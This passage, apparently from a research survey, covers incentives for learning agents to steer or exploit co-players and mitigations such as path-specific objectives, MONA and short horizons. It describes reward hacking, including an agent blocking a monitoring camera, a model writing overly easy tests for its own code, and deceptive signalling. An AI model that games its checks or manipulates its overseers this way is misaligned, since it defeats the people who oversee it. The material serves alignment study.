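A learning co-player is in a similar position, and how stable it is depends partly on how much of its experience comes from this one agent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand many influences. A co-player that trains with thousands of partners would have some of the same protection, while one that trains with a single partner would have none. Grim is an extreme case because a single defection makes it defect forever. An agent that always means to cooperate but has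 a 5% chance of defecting by accident each round has only about a 36% chance of getting through twenty rounds without triggering this.

The extra computation for training may not stay modest either. The recommender's designers could write preferences directly into their simulation, but a policy baseline for a co-player requires running the co-player's learning a second time, in which it plays with the default agent.

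### When the co-player can be provoked

Suppose the agent knows it is playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against grim. If the default is to cooperate, grim would have cooperated forever, so the agent scores every plan against a co-player that always cooperates. Permanent defection scores 50 and permanent cooperation 30. This scoring removes the incentive to steer grim, but also the incentive to avoid provoking it, so the agent defects. Grim retaliates from the second round on, and the agent earns 14 instead of 30, while grim's total falls from 30 to 9.

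The agent scores one action at a time, taking its later policy as given, and defecting now always adds two points to the score. Even an agent that expects to cooperate in all later rounds would therefore defect, because defecting now scores 32 and cooperating scores 30.

A different default would not help. If the default is to defect, the substituted co-player defects from the second round on, whatever the agent does now. Defecting now scores 14 and cooperating scores 12. This time the agent forecasts its total correctly but still defects, because it treats the retaliation as unaffected by its choice.

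The default affects how well the agent prepares. Suppose that before the first round it can buy insurance for 1 point that pays 1 point in every later round in which the co-player defects. With cooperation as the default, the agent expects no defections and declines the insurance. It then provokes grim into defecting and misses 9 points in payouts. With defection as the default, it buys the insurance. A designer should therefore choose a default close to what the agent will actually do, though this only improves the forecast and gives the agent no reason to avoid provoking grim.

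The objective also keeps the agent from benefiting from information here. When the co-player was equally likely to be grim or an unconditional cooperator, an informant's report raised an ordinary agent's average from 32 to 40. A path-specific agent defects against both types, so it earns 32 with or without the report. The only useful fact about grim is how it would react to a defection, and the score omits that reaction. If the chance of an unconditional cooperator is 0.4, the path-specific agent averages 28.4, less than the 30 it would get by always cooperating, which requires no information about the co-player.

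In hawk-dove, the same rule protects the co-player by stopping the agent from fighting to wear it down. That co-player counts fights, and grim remembers a defection. In both cases the agent's action changes a memory, which then changes the agent's later reward. An objective that removes this path removes both deterrence and exploitation, because the graph doesn't show which changes are welcome.

The usual measure of regret, called *external regret*, also holds the co-player's moves fixed and so ignores its reactions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A player that took the same action in the last two rounds earns ½ for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. No plan beats repeating one action forever, because a round that earns 1 is always followed by a round that earns 0. But external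 regret scores each switch as if it had no later consequences, so a player that never switches appears to give up half a point in every round.

*Policy regret* instead compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls external regret inadequate for opponents that adapt, and uses a version of policy regret for whole policies. Because policy regret counts the opponent's reactions, an agent that minimised it would have good reason to cooperate with grim. For the same reason, it would again have an incentive to steer the hawk-dove co-player. It would fight, because fighting is the best fixed action once that co-player has given in.

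An agent that ignores reactions loses little against some co-players. Arora and colleagues prove that two players with no external regret also have little policy regret if each one's play barely changes when the other's last $m$ moves change. Standard no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights meet this condition if $m$ is small compared with the square root of the number of rounds. For a game of 10,000 rounds, that means far fewer than 100 moves. So the theorem covers a few moves that provoke a slow learner, but not a long series of moves that gradually changes how it plays. Grim doesn't meet the condition, because a single defection is enough to change its play.

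### Where to draw the boundary

How much reward the agent loses under this objective can depend on how the designer labels the other agent's memory. Tit-for-tat stores one fact, the agent's last move. If the designer counts this as learning, the agent scores its actions as if tit-for-tat were unaffected, defects throughout and earns 14. If the designer counts it as part of the visible history of the game, which is robust, the agent foresees the retaliation, cooperates and earns 30. The designer could reclassify grim's memory in the same way. But the hawk-dove co-player's count of fights is also visible history, and treating it as robust restores the agent's reason to fight.

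*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a system can also influence someone through a variable outside the boundary. In its example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents and makes more money when the new players buy expensive weapons. After losing to someone with a flashy mace, a new player overrates maces, although the cheaper longsword is just as good. The designer treats the player's ranking of weapons as delicate, so the system has to predict purchases as if the match had not changed that ranking. But a player who watches a mace in use also learns how to fight with one, and this knowledge lies outside the boundary.

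In the system's data, the ranking and the knowledge always change together, so a predictor can fit the data by attributing purchases to either one. If it attributes them to the knowledge, substituting the old ranking makes no difference, and the system keeps matching new players with mace-wielders.

A co-player's recent moves could leak in this way. Suppose the agent learns to predict its future reward from the co-player's policy, which is delicate, and the co-player's recent moves, which are not. The moves follow from the policy, so the predictor may rely on the moves alone. The agent then still gets credit for making the co-player cooperate, because the cooperative moves remain in the simulation after the designer swaps the policy.

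More data may help only a little. To tell the two predictors apart, the system needs cases where the knowledge changed and the ranking did not, and Armstrong and Gorman point out that such cases are rare and strange. Their example is a player who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. A system might then base its treatment of everyone on this one player. For a co-player, the equivalent might be games where someone had switched its learning off, and those may be unrepresentative in other ways.

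The designer can move more variables inside the boundary, but a commenter on the same post warns that each addition makes the agent less able to do its job. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund's experiments show the consequences.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained path-specific agents in two small games with another agent. They removed the path to the other agent's decision, which is stricter than removing the path to its learning. In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

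An ordinary signaller always defends, which deceives the target whenever the signaller is weak. Its average payoff is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$. The path-specific signaller ignores its effect on the target and retreats when weak. Its average payoff is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, so honesty lowers the payoff by only 0.1.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number that the target has to guess, and it is rewarded only through the target's guess. It could do well by reporting the number honestly. With that path removed, every report scores the same, so the path-specific agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method rules out persuasion, teaching and coordination as well as deception.

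They compared it with *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a safe reference policy if the check fails. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But shielding requires a definition of the forbidden influence, and a designer may turn to path-specific objectives to avoid writing one. The check also went through every possible situation in a one-step game with a fixed target policy, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every situation could become intractable in larger problems.

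### What experiments cannot reveal

Even with the right boundary, the designer has to estimate what the co-player would have learned after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect beyond one time step, however many games are run. This is because the score requires two versions of the same event, one following the real action and one following the default.

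Suppose an agent opens a ball game with one of two serves, each equally likely to send the ball left or right. Its partner learns to stand where the ball landed. The pair later score 1 if the partner is on the same side as the ball, which in real play it always is.

Now the agent scores the first serve with the second as its default. The ball lands where the first serve sent it, but the partner stands where it would have learned to stand from the second serve. The score is 1 if the same gust of wind would have carried both serves the same way, and 0 if it would have carried them opposite ways. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the score averages ½. Because the agent can never play both serves in the same wind, experiments can show only that each serve goes left half the time, which fits all three cases.

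Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, prove a similar limit for the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions. They avoid it by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible values of each variable have a known order and a larger random disturbance never moves the variable down that order, whatever came before. In the ball game, the same wind would then carry both serves the same way, so the score would be 1.

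Data cannot refute this assumption, because Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that every environment of the kind they study has a noise-monotonic model that matches its observed behaviour. The assumption can still produce wrong counterfactuals. In a test where six agents moved through a graph and the true causal model was known, their estimates were robust to small mistakes about the agents' policies, but assuming the wrong order for the variables could cause large errors.

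A software co-player makes the problem easier because a designer can copy it and run the copy. The simulator then determines the serves, typically by using the same random numbers for each. This is a convention of the simulator, and drawing the random numbers differently could change the score.

A designer can also remove the co-player's part in more than one way. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulated sepsis patient whom an AI and a clinician treat together. In one failed case, a different treatment at step 10 would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the patient's condition. These figures add up only because the second measures what would be lost if the patient's condition were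 returned to its original course after the agents had already responded. The effect through the patient could differ from 0.446 if it were measured with the agents' actions held at their original values. Subtracting the part that runs through the co-player can therefore give a different score from holding the co-player at its default.

### Counterfactual scores that keep the incentive

Several recent methods for teams of agents use similar counterfactuals to assign credit, but they do not remove the incentive to steer. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on COMA, which compares the value of the team's joint action with the average value over the actions one agent might have taken instead, holding the other agents' actions fixed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's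 result with the result of a run without one of the agents.

In each case, the subtracted amount does not depend on which action the agent chose, so it works like the baseline in the score-function estimator. If the team's reward includes a later gain from what a teammate learned, the agent still gets credit for that gain. A path-specific objective removes that credit because it calculates the agent's reward as if the agent had not influenced the teammate's learning.

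*MAGIC* (2026) goes further and uses an agent's influence on its teammates in training. It measures that influence by replacing the agent's action with several alternatives and using a learned model to predict how much the teammates' future states would differ. Like a path-specific objective, this method requires predicting how others would have fared after a different action. A forecaster built to remove steering therefore also provides most of what an agent would need to steer well.

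## Short horizons and episode boundaries

A short horizon counts reward only until the co-player next updates. Unlike a path-specific objective, it does not require a forecast of what the co-player would have learned from games that never took place, and it works even on learners that a stop-gradient does not affect. But it also removes every other reason to plan past the cut-off, and it fails if the co-player can change early enough for the agent to profit before then.

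### How patient an agent must be to steer

Suppose a move costs the agent $c$ now and changes the co-player in a way that brings the agent a single gain $g$ after $k$ updates. If the agent discounts rewards by $\gamma$ per update, the move pays when

$$\gamma^k g > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \gamma > \left(\frac{c}{g}\right)^{1/k}$$

In the two-episode prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the first episode lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises it by 2 one update later, so steering no longer increases the agent's discounted return once the discount factor falls to one half. The table lists the threshold for other cases.

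| Gain divided by cost | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| **10** | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.977 |
| **100** | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.955 |

The threshold for $\gamma$ is lower if the gain lasts. If the agent gained 2 after every later update instead of just the first, the total would be $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the loss of 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

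Programmers usually set the discount per step of the game, which makes the threshold easy to misjudge. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and steering the co-player lowers an agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 10 one episode later. An agent with $\gamma = 0.96$ values the later gain at 0.17, so it doesn't steer. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values it at 3.7, so it does. A designer might raise $\gamma$ from 0.96 to 0.99 for reasons unrelated to the co-player.

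Discounting reduces the incentive to steer but can't eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.5 per update, an agent still benefits from giving up reward now if that brings more than 1,024 times as much reward ten updates later. If the objective instead excludes all reward after the co-player's next update, gains beyond that point can't create an incentive to steer, however large they are.

The co-player's designer can use the same arithmetic by making the co-player learn more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris et al., 2022) studies learners such as a seller who sets prices by watching what a customer buys. A patient customer might refuse a good offer today to get a lower price later. If the seller reacts to each decision only after $D$ rounds, the refusal changes nothing until then. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the customer can gain at most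 $\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ from refusing, and so never gives up more than that in any round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 50 rounds reduces this limit to about 0.05, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the same protection takes about 750 rounds. The delay also slows learning from honest customers. In the simplest version, it can multiply the seller's total loss by $D$, although the paper reduces this factor to an added term in several settings by processing feedback in batches.

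At the other extreme, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) propose in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. Any finite loss of reward then averages out to zero, so the agent benefits from steering whenever it permanently improves the co-player's behaviour, however many updates that takes. They designed this objective because a discounted one effectively counts rewards only about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. They report that it led to better long-term outcomes than methods that ignored the co-player's learning or anticipated only a few updates.

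### Training on a whole trial

M-FOS shows what an agent can learn when its objective covers many co-player updates. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat each episode of the original game as one step of a larger game, which later work calls a *trial*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trial runs as follows:

1. Both agents start with random policies and play an episode.
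2. The co-player updates its policy with its usual learning rule.
3. M-FOS looks at both agents' previous policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
4. After 100 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts M-FOS to increase its total reward over the trial.

M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of policies lead to high total reward. Lu and colleagues trained it with two general-purpose methods: PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. The PPO version used a discount factor of 0.99 per episode, so giving up some reward now is worthwhile if it brings back twice as much within 68 updates.

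The table gives the average reward per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where permanent cooperation earns −1 and permanent mutual defection earns −2.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
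| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough. It then alternated between defecting and an extortion-like policy that kept cooperation worthwhile for the learner but gave M-FOS most of the benefit. The naive learner did worse than it would have under permanent mutual defection, because it needed several updates to stop cooperating and M-FOS defected in the meantime.

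The result against LOLA is less certain. For each pairing, Lu and colleagues reported the better of their two training methods. The genetic algorithm produced the −0.73 in the table, but with PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02, close to what mutual cooperation earns.

In repeated matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner by repeatedly pulling the learner's policy towards exploitable choices. LOLA drifted to the equilibrium and won only 0.02. Lu and colleagues suspect that M-FOS does better in the prisoner's dilemma because LOLA anticipates only one update. But M-FOS can also jump to any policy between episodes, while LOLA moves in small gradient steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. Training M-FOS on trials of different lengths would isolate it. With one-episode trials, the co-player's first update would come after the last reward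 in M-FOS's objective, so M-FOS would have no incentive to influence that update.

Even with a long horizon, M-FOS can start too late. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 if neither swerves. After its first update, LOLA usually committed to driving straight, when M-FOS had only played a random first episode. M-FOS then averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening policy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

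### Resetting memory and cutting credit

At an episode boundary, a designer can erase the agent's memory or stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, and these have different effects.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, distinguish between memory of the current episode so far, which they call *history*, and memory across the episodes of a trial, which they call *context*. Their agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that stores its memory in a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the trial, and Shaper is trained on its total reward for the trial. Garcia Segura and colleagues' ShapeLLM adapts this kind of trial training to language models.

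Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method that also trains on whole trials but has no memory beyond the agent's current observation, which in the prisoner's dilemma includes the previous round. The table shows the agent's reward per round against a naive learner, arranged by memory and credit.

| | Credit stops at the end of the episode | Credit covers the whole trial |
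|---|---|---|
| **No memory across episodes** | Naive learner: −2.0 | Good Shepherd: −1.0 |
| **Memory across episodes** | Not tested | Shaper: −0.1 |

The Good Shepherd steered its co-player out of mutual defection without remembering earlier episodes. It could do this because a fixed policy that reciprocates is enough to teach a naive learner to cooperate. Its co-player earned −1.3, while the co-player of Shaper, which does remember earlier episodes, earned −2.8, so memory made the steering much more exploitative. The naive learner differs from the other agents in more than how far its credit extends, so the top row is only a rough test of cutting credit. Xie and colleagues' no-influence agent, which belongs in the empty cell, used information from earlier interactions without steering, though in other games.

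Memory matters more in matching pennies, where a naive learner can find a good reply to any fixed policy. The Good Shepherd scored 0.0 there, while Shaper scored 0.9. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues erased Shaper's hidden state between episodes. With two-round episodes, its reward fell from 0.5 to 0.0. With 100-round episodes, it stayed at 0.5, because Shaper had time to work out the co-player's current policy again in each episode. Some of that 0.5 may not come from steering, since an agent that recognises a predictable policy can beat it without changing it.

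A further test in the prisoner's dilemma shows that a reset can deprive an agent of useful information about its co-player. The co-player stopped learning after two episodes, so there was nothing left to steer. Shaper changed its play to suit the now-fixed policy, defecting both against co-players that had ended up cooperating and against those that had ended up defecting. It earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context.

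A memory reset can therefore remove learning and leave steering in place, the opposite of what the design is meant to do. Cutting credit is closer to the goal because an agent can keep everything it has learned about the co-player and still have no reason to steer the co-player.

### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that counts only its next reward can't plan, but someone else can plan for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a one-step objective with an overseer's judgement of whether each action will be useful later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

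$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must base approval on a prediction of the action's usefulness and not on what actually happens afterwards.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to earn high reward in a way the designer would not want. Exploitative steering has the same form, because the agent uses early moves to change the co-player and later moves to benefit from that change.

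Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing action $a_i$ has an instrumental control incentive on the state $s_i$ that the action directly produces, and on the immediate reward and approval for that action, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has such an incentive on all later states and rewards.

The proof applies the path criterion for a single decision. An ordinary learner's objective includes every later reward $r_j$, and the action $a_i$ can affect each one through a path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$. A MONA agent's only utilities are the immediate reward and approval, and no path from a later state reaches them. If a co-player updates between steps $i$ and $i+1$, its new policy is part of $s_{i+1}$, so the agent has no incentive to influence that policy.

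### What happens as the horizon grows

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small gridworld, a game on a square board. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent gains 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Blocking the camera brings no extra reward until the second box goes in, so the agent has to look far enough ahead to find it worthwhile.

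Approval was based on the value of each position for a policy that did the intended task. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box as intended. As its horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, short-sighted agents failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

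In another run, training started from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behaviour. This suggests that the one-step objective can eliminate the behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

An agent with a longer horizon does not always earn more reward or make more dangerous plans. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the better path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also point out that an agent may end up following a plan longer than its horizon if the first moves look good for other reasons.

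None of these experiments tests whether MONA stops one learner from steering another. Farquhar and colleagues did try a multi-agent setting, a series of auctions between two language-model agents. Each agent kept the difference between its limit and the price it paid. They expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary training, and to keep competing under MONA. The agents under ordinary training explored several ways to coordinate, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect problems with the training set-up, which had longer episodes and several agents updating at once.

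Later work adds only a little. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the gridworld's exact approval with classifiers that learned to recognise intended and unwanted behaviour. In the original team's released data, ordinary PPO training produced the unwanted plan 91.5% of the time. MONA produced it 0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best run also produced the unwanted plan 0% of the time, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

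That zero is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to carry out a bad plan. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath says longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the unwanted one.

### What a short horizon costs

How much payoff an agent loses by having a short horizon depends heavily on where the cut-off falls. Suppose the agent plays a 100-round episode against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If its objective covers the whole episode, it does best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 302. If the objective covers only the current round, it always defects and gets 104. The totals are the same against grim. An objective that stops at the end of the episode therefore still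 gives the agent a reason not to provoke a co-player that retaliates within the episode. A path-specific objective can remove that reason.

Cooperation that depends on changing a co-player's policy is harder to keep. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, which get credit only for rewards within the current episode, then gradually replaced those learners with copies of M-FOS. When paired in the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents came close to full cooperation, unlike naive learners. Most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat.

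Removing an agent's incentive to steer can also hurt its co-player. In a gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Shaper picked up nearly all the coins in the early episodes, especially the "defect" ones, which left its co-player mostly "cooperate" coins to learn from. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and the naive co-player 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other earned 5.6 each.

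A short horizon also prevents investments unrelated to steering. A robot that spends an hour tidying a workshop so that it can work faster the next day gets no credit for this if its objective stops at midnight. An overseer's approval can reward such investments, but only if the overseer can foresee their benefits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reports how well an expert policy would do from each position, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. But they say it would probably not find moves like the one AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder even to top Go players. Because of such drawbacks, they advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025.

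Short horizons can reduce performance less than the measured reward suggests. In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. MONA training used the same rewards but kept the coding score from influencing the tests. The model then earned less measured reward, but its code did better on independent tests.

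### Co-players that change before the cut-off

A short horizon can't remove the incentive to steer another agent if the benefit arrives within that horizon. If an agent plays hawk-dove with a co-player that yields after two fights, fighting every round earns 0 in each of the first two rounds and 4 in each later round, while giving way earns 1 per round. Giving way earns more over two rounds (2 against 0), but fighting earns more over three (4 against 3), so a three-round horizon is long enough to make steering worthwhile. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which concerns systems that can change what their users want, similarly warns that myopic systems can still have incentives to influence people and are less capable than systems with longer horizons.

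Many learners update before an episode ends. In Kim and colleagues' model, every agent can update after every step. An episode-long objective then covers many of the co-player's updates, and MONA's theorem gives no protection if an update happens quickly enough to be part of $s_i$ and affect the immediate reward.

A fixed-length window has a similar weakness. If the co-player updates after round 100 and the agent always counts the next ten rounds, including the current one, its moves in rounds 92 to 100 get credit for what happens after the update. The window has to shrink as the update approaches, or the agent has to know when updates happen, which it may not if the co-player belongs to someone else.

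### Memory and value estimates that cross the boundary

An agent's effects on the world remain after its memory is erased. In the Coin Game, the memoryless Good Shepherd earned 5.4 per episode against a naive learner that earned −4.2, slightly more than the 4.6 that Shaper earned. Khan and colleagues found that an agent can often infer recent moves from the board. For example, when two players and a new coin are on the same square, both players have usually just gone for the previous coin. Notes, shared files and the co-player's memory could also preserve information across a reset.

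After each episode, a designer can reset a software co-player to the state it was in before. The agent then gains nothing in later episodes from having changed the co-player, but the co-player also loses whatever it learned.

Credit can also cross the boundary through a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the reward still to come. Many algorithms save time by *bootstrapping*, which means adding up a few real rewards and using this prediction for the rest. Suppose the agent in the two-episode prisoner's dilemma counts only its first-episode reward, but its software adds a value estimate for the situation at the end of that episode. An accurate estimate is 0 if the co-player has learned to cooperate and −2 if it has learned to defect. Opening with cooperation then scores −1, compared with −2 for defection, so the agent again has the full incentive to steer its co-player.

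To prevent this, the designer has to set the value estimate to zero at the boundary. This step is easy to miss because software often deliberately bootstraps when an episode ends only due to a time limit. Even a discount factor of zero may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues found that myopic Q-learning sometimes behaved non-myopically.

### Approval that rewards steering

An overseer's approval can have the same effect as a value estimate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best far-sighted policy would earn, a MONA agent learns a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. In a game with a learning co-player, however, the best far-sighted policy may steer the co-player, and such approval would then teach the agent to do the same.

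The risk grows as approval depends more on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome and passes on the resulting reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues tested an intermediate version, in which a frozen model finished the task from the point the agent had reached and approval depended on the result. The multi-step problem returned because the agent learned to set up the frozen model's decisions.

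Approval based on simulated games with a learning co-player would carry the same risk. If the co-player learns from the agent's move and then plays in a way that gives the agent more reward, the overseer will approve of moves that steer the co-player. The overseer could stop the simulated co-player from learning, or have it learn what it would have learned from a default action, but this brings back the forecasting problem of path-specific objectives.

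An overseer might also deliberately approve of some steering, such as cooperating first to teach a co-player to cooperate. In the two-episode game, any approval bonus above 1 for opening with cooperation would be enough to make the agent do so. The agent would then be steering because the overseer judged it worthwhile, but it would also have an incentive to influence that judgement, since MONA's theorem doesn't rule out the agent influencing the approval itself.

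## How outer-loop selection brings steering back

Developers usually train several agents, with different settings or random seeds, and keep the ones that do best. Each agent's ordinary training is the *inner loop*, and the selection among agents is the *outer loop*. If the results depend on what co-players have learned, the outer loop can favour agents that steer, even when no agent's training objective gives it credit for steering. The outer loop in M-FOS is designed to produce agents that steer, but a developer who only wants better performance may add one that has the same effect.

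### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, automated this kind of selection. In a common version of their method:

1. Many learners train in parallel. Each has its own parameters and its own *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate that ordinary training leaves alone.
2. After a set number of training steps, called the *interval*, the algorithm scores every learner.
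3. Each learner in the bottom fifth copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a random learner in the top fifth.
4. The algorithm changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

The score can differ from what the inner loop optimises. In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent but selected them on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly. This flexibility is the method's main attraction, but it also means that a designer can remove all credit for steering from the training objective while the score still rewards it.

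The hawk-dove co-player that yields after two fights shows how this could happen. Suppose the inner loop counts only the current round, so agents learn to give way for 1 point instead of fighting for 0. One agent has not learned this yet and fights twice. Its co-player gives way from then on, and the agent earns 4 per round. If the outer loop scores the agents on round ten, the fighter gets 4 and the agents that give way get 1, so the outer loop copies the fighter even though the score does not refer to the co-player's learning.

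Copying can spread such an agent quickly. Each learner in the top fifth gets one copy per round on average, so a lineage that stays in the top fifth doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, a single learner's descendants could fill the top fifth in about eight rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that agents soon spread through the population if they had been lucky in exploring their environment.

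### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop could undo a short horizon. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player's move is simply the agent's own previous move. The agent can't observe that move, and it receives these rewards:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent defected last step** | −½ | −1 |
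| **Agent cooperated last step** | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns ½ more than cooperating. But cooperating now raises the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating is worthwhile when $\gamma > ½$. A learner with a discount factor of 0 counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. It passes the test if it defects, because cooperating would mean giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

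The inner loop used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 to adjust each learner's single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training to tune the learning rate, and scored each learner only on its reward in the last step of the interval. Large populations often failed the test by mostly cooperating, although the rewards and the inner loop's discount factor had not changed.

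Failures were more common with larger populations. Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain unusually cooperative learners, which selection then preserves. The starting parameters came from a normal distribution, so about 1.4% of learners began with a probability of cooperating above 0.9. A population of ten would have about a 13% chance of including at least one of these learners, while a population of 1,000 would include about 14.

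Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, which let the outer loop act more often. The inner loop pushes every learner towards defection, and a short interval gives it less time to do so between rounds of copying. Intervals in practice can be much longer than in this test, where some lasted a single step. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their game-playing agents for one to ten million steps between rounds of copying, and their translation models for 2,000. Long intervals give the inner loop more time to undo the effects of selection, but they also give co-players more time to learn, so the score can include more of the gain from steering.

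A second test, without a game, had a similar result. A predictor had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero on the next step, and so easy to predict. Guessing above 0.5 added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on that step but reduced the error later. Plain gradient descent passed this test too, while large populations with population-based training often guessed above 0.5.

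### Longer scores and correlated policies

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that the outer loop can score agents over a longer period than the inner loop does. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the parameters to maximise total reward over the interval. This outer loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Over ten steps, the total includes the later benefit of cooperating in any of the first nine, whereas over one step it includes only the reward that the inner loop already counts.

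Population-based training, however, also produced cooperation when the interval was one step. The other reason they suggest is a correlation between an agent's current policy and the situation that the policy has created. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability $p$, and let $s$ be 1 if it cooperated in the previous step and 0 if it defected. Its expected reward in the current step is

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

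The inner loop asks how this reward would change if the agent acted differently now, with $s$ already fixed, so a higher $p$ lowers the reward. The outer loop compares learners with different policies. If a learner's policy has hardly changed since the previous step, then $s$ also averages $p$, and its expected score is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This rises with $p$, so more cooperative learners tend to score higher, even though each would have scored better by defecting in that step. The REINFORCE outer loop avoids this effect at an interval of one because it credits the latest action, while population-based training credits the whole policy.

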